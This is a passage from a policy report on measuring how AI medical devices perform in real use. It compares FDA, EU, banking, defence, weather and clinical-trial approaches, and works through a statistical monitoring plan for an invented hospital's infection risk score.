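US rules rely heavily on reports of individual incidents. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* complains that the FDA's reporting tool only has categories for malfunctions, injury or death. The association suggests adding ways to report an unstable algorithm, or a mismatch between the training data and the patients a hospital treats. This would help with sudden or obvious faults, but not with a decline in performance that no single case would reveal.

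The association also wants the FDA to consider requiring manufacturers to monitor their devices, with anything from periodic retests to continuous surveillance depending on the risk. It represents hospitals, which would otherwise bear much of the cost, but the proposal also makes sense because a manufacturer can combine records from many hospitals and detect a decline that would take each hospital alone years to confirm.

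The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices encouraged manufacturers to plan for monitoring. According to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), the agency aims to finalise that guidance over the coming year and to draft separate advice on generative AI. A predetermined change control plan can commit a manufacturer to testing its own updates, but most authorised AI devices have no such plan.

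### The ECRI contract

On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), a US health care safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. According to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), ECRI will form a Clinical AI Advisory Group of US hospitals, analyse 12 months of data from devices in use, and publish the results in interactive dashboards and evaluation reports. Hospital recruitment runs through March 2027.

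ECRI will also test selected devices in its own laboratory, according to the Taiwanese news report *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026). Testing the same device in a laboratory and in hospitals could help separate software faults from problems with how a hospital uses the device.

The contract could provide much of what hospitals now lack, but if data collection starts only when recruitment ends, a full year of data will not exist before spring 2028. A year is long enough to include every season but too short to reveal a slow decline like that of EuroSCORE, whose predictions became steadily less accurate over a decade. Hospitals that volunteer may also be better at managing AI than the rest.

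There are also far more devices than one project can examine closely. The FDA has authorised over 1,600, according to Yesil. Lunde blames the shortage of good studies of such devices on weak financial incentives, the difficulty of running trials at several hospitals, and a system that lets manufacturers rely on a device's similarity to an earlier one. ECRI's project could make multi-hospital trials easier, since the hospitals would already be working together.

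ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, described the work at a conference in November but gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Much will depend on which measurements ECRI chooses. If all the hospitals have to define outcomes the same way, ECRI's instructions could become a measurement standard in practice, at least for the devices it covers. If each hospital sends whatever figures it already collects, the dashboards will mix real differences in performance with differences in how hospitals count outcomes.

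Schabacker also questioned how much protection human review provides. A hospital can require a clinician to look at every X-ray that AI has interpreted, but a brief glance does not show how often clinicians catch serious errors. He wants hospitals to decide, before they start using a device, how they will audit how often clinicians catch these errors and who has the authority to take the device offline.

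Separately from the contract, ECRI has asked clinicians across the US to report incidents in which an AI tool may have contributed to an error. It investigates the reports and tells the people who sent them what it found. Such reports can reveal problems that nobody had thought to measure, but they can't show how common a problem is because nobody knows how many cases went unreported.

The FDA is also funding work on a measurement method. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) describes a contract under which several language models will judge AI-written radiology reports across a million examinations. A method tested on that scale could become a useful standard for evaluating free text, provided it specifies which model versions it uses as judges.

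### Back-testing in banks

Bank regulators addressed similar problems in 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. It covered any quantitative method that a bank used to turn data into estimates, from credit scores to loss forecasts. Banks were to review each model at least once a year and check whether changes in their customers, products or markets meant they needed a new one.

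The guidance also recommended back-testing, which means comparing a model's forecasts with actual outcomes from a period the developers had not used to build it. The guidance let each bank choose the statistical test and decide how much error was acceptable.

Under SR 11-7, banks were also to track overrides, the cases where people overruled a model. The regulators regarded frequent or successful overrides as a sign that the model needed work. Tracking overrides is sensible but can miss a failing model. In the earlier example, half of the nurse's 16 overrides were right and half were wrong. A manager who looked only at overrides would see no cause for concern, although the nurse had accepted 12 of the AI's 20 mistakes.

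One older banking rule did set both a method and a threshold. In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of regulators, published a test for models of trading losses. Each day, the model estimated a loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in 100. Supervisors counted the days on which losses exceeded the estimate over 250 trading days, about a year. That count determined the multiplier they used to calculate how much capital the bank had to hold.

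| Days over the estimate | Zone | Capital multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3 |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 3.4 to 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 |

Losses exceed an accurate model's estimate on an average of 2.5 days a year, and such a model has an 11% chance of reaching the yellow zone through bad luck. If losses exceed the estimate three times as often as they should, the model still has a 13% chance of staying in the green zone. The yellow zone lets supervisors investigate the cause before they conclude that a model is bad.

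A regulator could write a similar rule for the invented hospital, which sees 250 infections every three months. At a sensitivity of 80%, the score misses about 50 of them. If 58 or more misses in 250 infections triggered a review, the hospital would face a needless review about 12% of the time, and would detect the new strain within 250 infections about 99% of the time.

The rule would be harder to apply in a hospital than in a bank. A bank's accounts show its losses by the next day, while a hospital has to search for the infections that raised no alarm. Acting on a forecast distorts the results in banks too, since traders can sell a risky holding. The Basel Committee encouraged banks to calculate, as an additional test, what they would have lost if they had kept the same holdings, but a hospital has no equivalent calculation for the patients it treats.

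### Human-machine teams in defence

US defence guidance comes closest to requiring tests of people and AI together. The Defense Department's AI office has divided testing into four parts: the model, its integration into a larger system, its use by people, and the whole system's performance in realistic operations. A model can therefore pass the first part and fail a later one if operators misunderstand its advice.

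The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires realistic testing before use, further testing after changes to the system, and controls that trained operators can readily understand. The directive binds the department's staff, who can make a contractor's tests a condition of sale, while hospitals rarely have that much influence over their suppliers.

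The directive doesn't set a general score that a person and a machine must reach together, and the same score would make little sense for both radar operators and drone pilots. But results from two programmes are hard to compare without the common measures that the National Academies called for.

### Which documents fix a number

| Document | Who has to measure | Threshold | Statistical method | Joint human-AI results |
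|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers, with help from deployers | None | None | Requires human oversight but no joint test |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturers | A "significant" increase in incidents | The manufacturer's choice | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that adopt it | The organisation's choice | The organisation's choice | None |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Anyone who adopts it | None | Metrics for classification | None |
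| SR 11-7 | Banks | The bank's choice | Back-testing, with no set test | Tracking of overrides |
| Basel back-testing rule | Banks with trading models | 5 and 10 days in 250 | A count with known error rates | None |
| US defence guidance | Military programmes | Set by each programme | Set by each programme | Tests with operators |

Of these documents, only the Basel rule sets both a threshold and a method, and it applies to only one kind of forecast. None of them sets a minimum level of performance for a person and an AI system working together.

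Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest to setting such a minimum. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. A provider could respond with an on-screen warning and a training course. A nurse might then understand automation bias and still accept most of the AI's wrong answers, and the Act does not require anyone to count how many are accepted.

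## What a standard evaluation method would have to specify

In autumn 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in real use. It received more than 100, according to MedTech Dive, and the commenters disagreed about whether the FDA should set new requirements. Researchers who study AI audits in other fields also disagree about whether new requirements are needed.

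### The case for and against common standards

Supporters of common standards want results that other people can compare and check. In *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World* (2025), AMIA, an association of health data specialists, asks for standardised metrics that cover patients' outcomes and clinicians' use of a device as well as its accuracy. It also asks for shared definitions, so that different hospitals can repeat the same assessment. The American Hospital Association wants standards that tell vendors which metrics to report, which results call for further evaluation, and what to tell users. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), the few frameworks for auditing AI differ in scope, metrics and method. Two auditors could therefore examine the same system and publish results that can't be compared.

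The hospital association would exempt decision-support tools that US law does not count as medical devices. The exemption could cover the hypothetical hospital's risk score if clinicians independently review its advice, but a missed infection does the same harm whether or not the law counts the software as a medical device.

Device manufacturers replied that monitoring depends too much on the device for a single method to work. Their US trade group AdvaMed wrote that "there is no one-size-fits all approach to performance monitoring". RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that AdvaMed and others want to rely on existing quality rules, which already require companies to collect feedback and handle complaints. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested that models that do not change on their own may need no monitoring after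 release.

The manufacturers are right that no single metric suits every use. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) compares a filter that keeps harmful videos from children with a system that looks for shoplifters. The filter should let very few harmful videos through, even if it also blocks some good ones, while a shop may accept false alerts to catch more thieves. But complaints would be unlikely to reveal the new strain in the invented hospital, where each ward misses less than one extra infection a month. Exempting fixed models would also be a mistake, since EuroSCORE's predictions became less accurate over a decade because patients and surgery had changed.

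Another objection is that people learn to game a fixed metric. Participants in NIST's workshops raised Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. If the standard required only sensitivity to be measured, the supplier of the invented score could reach 100% by triggering an alarm for every patient. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) warns that companies will look for loopholes in fixed standards. It favors audits of performance over audits of process, and sees a role for informal audits by outsiders, such as Bloomberg's examination of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

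Standards also go out of date. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, point out that within a year ChatGPT gained a new underlying model and the ability to interpret and generate images. They expect a standard written today to be inadequate a year later, and think that a growing number of inconsistent standards is actively harmful. They propose a permanent board to keep audit methods current. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the difficult choice such a board would face between revising its requirements as fast as the technology changes and using phrases such as "best practices", which give an auditor little guidance.

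A middle position is to standardise the procedure and the report, and leave metrics and thresholds to each field. Tamponi and colleagues propose something close to this for the EU's AI Act. All fields would share terms and principles but have their own tests, and providers could add new methods to a common repository.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) reviewed recommendations for AI evaluation and found far more concern about how people report evaluations than about how they carry them out. This offers some support for concentrating on the report, but it is weak evidence that reporting is the bigger problem, because poor reporting also hides poor practice.

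### Precedents from weather forecasting and clinical trials

Weather services have compared their models under common rules for years. WMO's *Standardized Verification of Deterministic NWP Products* (2012), from the World Meteorological Organization, sets out how national and international centres should score their global forecasts:

- Every centre reports the same mandatory scores, such as the mean error of temperature at three pressure levels, and calculates them with the same formulas.
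- It checks forecasts on the same map grid and against the same list of weather-balloon stations, which the organisation updates every year.
- Scores that need a baseline use one shared record of typical weather for each day of the year.
- Each centre sends its scores every month to a lead centre, which calculates their margins of error.
- Once a year, each centre documents how it applied the rules, and it reports changes to its model.

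According to WMO, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) is the lead centre, and its role is to provide consistent comparisons. The procedure does not set a pass mark.

Centres also check each forecast against their own best estimate of what the weather was. That estimate comes partly from the centre's model and may share its errors, so the balloons provide a more independent check. A standard for hospitals could similarly combine each hospital's own records with a shared set of cases that outside experts have labelled.

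These rules are stricter than the middle position because they fix the metrics as well as the procedure. They work because the centres all forecast the same things. Nurmi (2003), in *Recommendations on the verification of local weather forecasts*, found standardisation much harder for local forecasts, since national services predict different things over different periods. He wrote that making everyone follow strict predefined scores had proved "difficult" and "undesirable". He recommended a common framework with a minimum set of scores and a fuller set for services that could manage it.

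Nurmi also wanted every forecast compared with a reference that takes no skill, such as assuming that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's. The comparison gives a skill score:

SS = (A − A_ref) / (A_perf − A_ref),

where A is the forecast's result on some metric, A_ref is the reference's result and A_perf is a perfect result. A skill of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than the reference.

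A common procedure is not enough, because two hospitals could follow it, report honestly, and still reach opposite conclusions about the same software if they used different measures. The invented risk score is an example. The simplest reference to compare it with is never raising an alarm. Judged by overall accuracy, the formula gives the score a skill of (0.89 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = −0.1, which is worse than the reference. Judged by net benefit, its skill is (0.07 − 0) / (0.10 − 0) = 0.7, which is better than the reference.

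Weather forecasting also provides evidence that a metric can change behaviour. According to Nurmi, squared-error scores penalise large misses heavily, so forecasters who fear such misses tend to forecast cautiously. A coarse model can also score better than a detailed one, which loses points whenever it puts a storm in slightly the wrong place. For small datasets, he preferred the average size of the errors, which large misses affect less. He also asked weather services to consider the detailed model's disadvantage when interpreting the scores.

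Clinical trials have a standard, CONSORT, that covers only the report. It is a checklist of the minimum that a report of a randomised trial should contain. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* dates its first publication to 1996 and lists updates in 2001, 2010 and 2025. More than 600 medical journals endorsed it, according to *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals*, a 2014 survey.

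The checklist seems to have helped, though probably less than its wide adoption suggests. *The influence of CONSORT on the quality of reporting* combined 50 studies that covered 16,222 trials. Reporting was better in endorsing journals on 25 of 27 measures, but only seven of the differences were statistically significant. In the largest of these, trials in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to report how they had hidden the next patient's treatment group from the staff enrolling patients. Journals that endorse a checklist may also be more careful in other ways, so CONSORT may not account for all of the difference. Even perfectly reported trials can't be compared if they measured different outcomes.

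A better middle position would have each field fix its metrics and definitions for everyone who uses the same kind of tool, but leave thresholds to the people who bear the consequences. Hospitals that use an infection score could all count infections the same way, even if one tolerates more false alarms because it has more nurses.

Preferring performance over process is also partly right, because an audit that only checked whether a hospital had a monitoring plan would pass a hospital that counted only alarms. A standard should therefore require hospitals to publish their results in enough detail for someone else to check them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests testing an audit's quality by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access.

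Some parts of a standard go out of date faster than others. A rule for counting infections could outlast many versions of the risk score, while a fixed set of questions for a chatbot might be too easy within a year.

### Questions that a method has to answer

Rao and colleagues sort the open questions from NIST's workshops under five headings. They don't answer the questions, but the list is a good guide to what a standard method would have to specify.

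| Heading | Questions still open | What a method would have to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Why monitor? | How does monitoring fit with auditing and risk management? | The decision that the results will inform, the outcome and the baseline |
| Who monitors? | Who is responsible, and who can act on a finding? | Who collects the data, who hears the result, who decides, and who can switch the system off |
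| What to monitor? | Do existing metrics suffice? Should riskier uses get more monitoring? | The metrics, the changes to expect, and how to measure the human contribution |
| When to monitor? | Should the calendar or an event trigger a check? | The label delay, the number of cases, and how often to test unaided work |
| How to monitor? | How should automated and human checks fit together? | The source of the labels, the statistical test, and the smallest fall that matters |

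Scheduled reviews and reviews triggered by events are both useful. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a clinical plan with weekly or monthly reviews, plus extra ones after an incident, a sudden shift in performance or a software update. Senior clinicians and safety staff would look at overrides, near misses, support requests and the time colleagues take to deal with the AI's output.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends more frequent monitoring for riskier systems and a short average time to detection. It also recommends recalibrating thresholds and statistical baselines every month or quarter, and after major changes. Resetting the baseline is risky because it can hide a series of small declines. It is safer to review the alarm thresholds regularly but keep the original baseline in every report.

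Choosing the metric requires knowing how staff will use the system. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Monitoring* describes a model that predicted which heart failure patients would return to hospital. Its AUROC met the usual standard, but most of the patients it flagged as high-risk did not return. A committee discovered this only by asking how often the flags were right. Patients may care about other things. Andrea Downing, who runs a patients' rights group, told the FDA that patients experience a device's mistakes as extra visits, extra tests and confusion about why their care has changed.

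A standard method would have to specify who is responsible for each model, since this is easy to leave vague. Some organisations in IHI's group assign each model to a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT specialist. Together they have the necessary expertise, but each may wait for the others to act. Health Data Management's report on a talk by ECRI's chief executive lists three separate powers that a hospital should assign in advance: overriding the system immediately, suspending it across a unit, and bringing it back into use.

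### How long it takes to detect a fall

The invented hospital knows from its first year that the score's sensitivity is 80%, and wants to know whether it has fallen to 70%. The number of infections it needs is

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²,

where p₀ is the baseline sensitivity and p₁ the lower one. The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, split between apparent falls and apparent rises. The 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. With p₀ = 0.8 and p₁ = 0.7,

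n = (1.96 × 0.400 + 0.842 × 0.458)² / 0.1² = 137.

The hospital sees about 19 infections a week, so it needs just over seven weeks, plus the time it takes for the last labels to arrive. Over those seven weeks, the score misses about 14 more infections than it would have at 80%. Each week of label delay adds about two more missed infections.

| Sensitivity falls from 80% to | Infections needed | Weeks | Weeks if the infection is half as common | Extra missed infections by then |
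|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 528 | 28 | 55 | 26 |
| 70% | 137 | 7 | 14 | 14 |
| 60% | 36 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

A small fall in sensitivity does more harm than a large one before the hospital can detect it, because it takes much longer to confirm. When the infection becomes half as common, detecting the fall takes twice as long, but the number of extra infections missed before the fall is detected stays the same.

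The seven-week figure depends on several assumptions, including that the 80% baseline is exact. If that baseline comes from a single year with 1,000 infections, the hospital needs data on about 163 new infections. If its sample from before the change is only as large as the one from after, it needs 294 infections, or 15 weeks of patients, from each period.

The wording of the question matters even more. With 137 infections, the hospital can show that sensitivity has fallen. Dolin and colleagues recommend testing whether it has fallen by more than a tolerated amount, here five points. For that, the hospital has to distinguish 70% from 75%, which takes 610 infections and about 32 weeks. Waiting that long before doing anything would be unwise, so the hospital can use the quicker test to decide when to investigate and the slower one to help decide whether to replace the score.

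Finally, the calculation covers a single check. If the hospital repeats it with each new group of 137 infections, about seven times a year, the yearly chance of at least one false alarm about a fall is roughly one in six. A strain that arrives halfway through one group may also go unnoticed until the next group is complete, nearly 11 weeks after it arrives. A weekly CUSUM chart of missed infections would help detect abrupt changes like this.

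### A plan for the invented hospital

The plan below answers the questions for the risk score. Its thresholds are choices that another hospital could reasonably make differently.

| Question | The hospital's answer |
|---|---|
| What decision will the results inform? | Whether to keep, adjust or switch off the score |
| Which outcomes matter? | How many patients develop the infection, and how many die within 30 days |
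| What is the baseline for outcomes? | Wards that had not yet received the score during its staggered introduction |
| What counts as a label? | An infection that a laboratory culture confirms within three days of the score |
| What is the baseline for the score? | A sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, measured over one year in silent mode |
| Which changes are likely? | Flu seasons, new strains, new laboratory equipment, supplier updates and new uses |
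| How late do labels come? | Up to a week, including the laboratory's work |
| What result starts a review? | 37 or more misses in 137 infections, or an alarm on the weekly chart |
| What else starts a review? | A software update, a serious incident or a new use |
| Who hears the result? | The clinical lead, the data scientist, the IT specialist, ward managers and the supplier |
| Who decides on the response? | The clinical lead, within two working days |
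| Who can switch the score off? | The senior doctor on duty, for one ward or the whole hospital |
| Who can bring it back? | The hospital's AI committee, after a test on recent patients |
| How does the hospital measure the human contribution? | Twice a year, ten nurses each judge 100 stored cases with the score |
| How often does it test unaided work? | At the same time, with 100 different cases and no score |
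| What does it publish? | The counts behind each percentage, margins of error, definitions, the software version and any changes to the plan |

At a sensitivity of 80%, the score should miss about 27 of 137 infections. The probability that it misses 37 or more is less than 3%, but rises to about 80% if sensitivity has fallen to 70%. A supplier could pass this check by lowering the alarm threshold, but that would also lower specificity, which the hospital publishes alongside sensitivity.

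A review does not automatically lead to retraining. The clinical lead first has the laboratory feed and the software version checked, then looks at which patients the score missed. If most of them were recovering from surgery, nurses could check surgical patients by hand for now.

Laboratory records list every positive culture, but they omit infections in patients nobody tested, and doctors may be less likely to order a culture when no alarm has sounded. Each month, a nurse therefore reads the notes of 50 randomly chosen patients who had no culture. If one in 100 such patients had an infection, the 600 reviews each year would find about six.

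The 37-miss rule must also change if treatment prompted by alarms prevents infections. In the earlier example, where early treatment prevented half of the flagged infections, measured sensitivity was 67%. If the score's true sensitivity then fell to 70%, measured sensitivity would fall to 54%. The hospital would need about 110 recorded infections to detect this drop, which would take roughly nine weeks, and it would start a review at 47 misses.

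That rule is valid only while staff treat the same share of flagged patients and the treatment works equally well. The hospital has to record how many flagged patients received antibiotics, and how soon. If that number changes, the hospital cannot tell from measured sensitivity alone whether the score or the staff's behavior has changed. The holdout group provides an undistorted check, but only for patients close to the alarm threshold.

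The work is manageable for a hospital of this size. Confirming 1,000 infections at ten minutes each takes 167 hours a year, the monthly reviews take 100 hours, and the nurses' tests take 133 hours at two minutes a case. The total is 400 hours, or about two and a half months of full-time work for one nurse, not including analysis of the results. A clinic with 20 infections a year would need nearly seven years to collect 137, so it would have to pool its results with those of similar clinics. That is possible only if they all count infections in the same way.

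### Where no accepted method exists

The plan would not work for a tool that writes discharge summaries. According to IHI, standard metrics do not fully apply to generated text, which someone has to judge for accuracy, completeness, tone and safety. IHI suggests structured review by clinicians as an early strategy, but two hospitals that follow this advice may still disagree about what makes a summary complete.

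Existing methods offer the least support for the nurses' tests. Rao and colleagues give "joint human-AI performance" as an example of something to monitor but don't say how to measure it. They also list feedback between people and AI systems as a research gap. Di Santi and Florida note that studies rarely measure or report how AI affects the abilities people retain over time.

It is still unsettled how the nurse and the score should work together during the test. She could give her own answer before seeing the score, see the score first, or review only the patients it flags. Each arrangement could produce a different result. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes ways to track how far AI has taken over AI research, says that such tests need rules for the collaboration, fixed in advance, and that the meaning of a good joint result depends on those rules. The hospital should therefore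 test the arrangement it uses on its wards, even if that makes its results harder to compare with another hospital's.

Researchers have not agreed on the measures either. Li and Nakahara have tested theirs only on a simulated analyst. Those measures cover corrections that an AI system remembers, and Li and Nakahara say that richer collaboration, such as dialogue, would need others. Kulveit and colleagues complain that most research still values collaboration mainly for improving headline results. A hospital that took this approach would not notice that a nurse who does well with the AI system's score is losing the ability to work without it.

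The plan also needs a minimum score for nurses working without the system. The nurses start at 75 correct decisions in 100, and the hospital might schedule extra practice if their average falls below 70. Any such minimum is partly a guess, because nobody has established how a nurse's score on stored cases relates to patient harm when the system fails.

Weather forecasting again offers a partial example. Nurmi asked national services to compare a computer model's raw output, a statistically corrected version, and the final forecast they give users. This comparison shows whether forecasters improve on the model, and a service can repeat it every day. The hospital could do the same with stored cases, where running the score alone takes almost no effort.

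A hospital cannot use outcomes to compare a nurse's judgment with a score, because the nurse's decision can change whether the patient falls ill, and the hospital sees only the result of the decision she made. A weather service can check the model's forecast and the forecaster's against the same rain because neither forecast changes the weather. To compare outcomes directly, the hospital would have to assign some patients to nurses without the score and others to the score without a nurse. The first assignment becomes hard to justify once the score is known to help, and few hospitals would accept the second.
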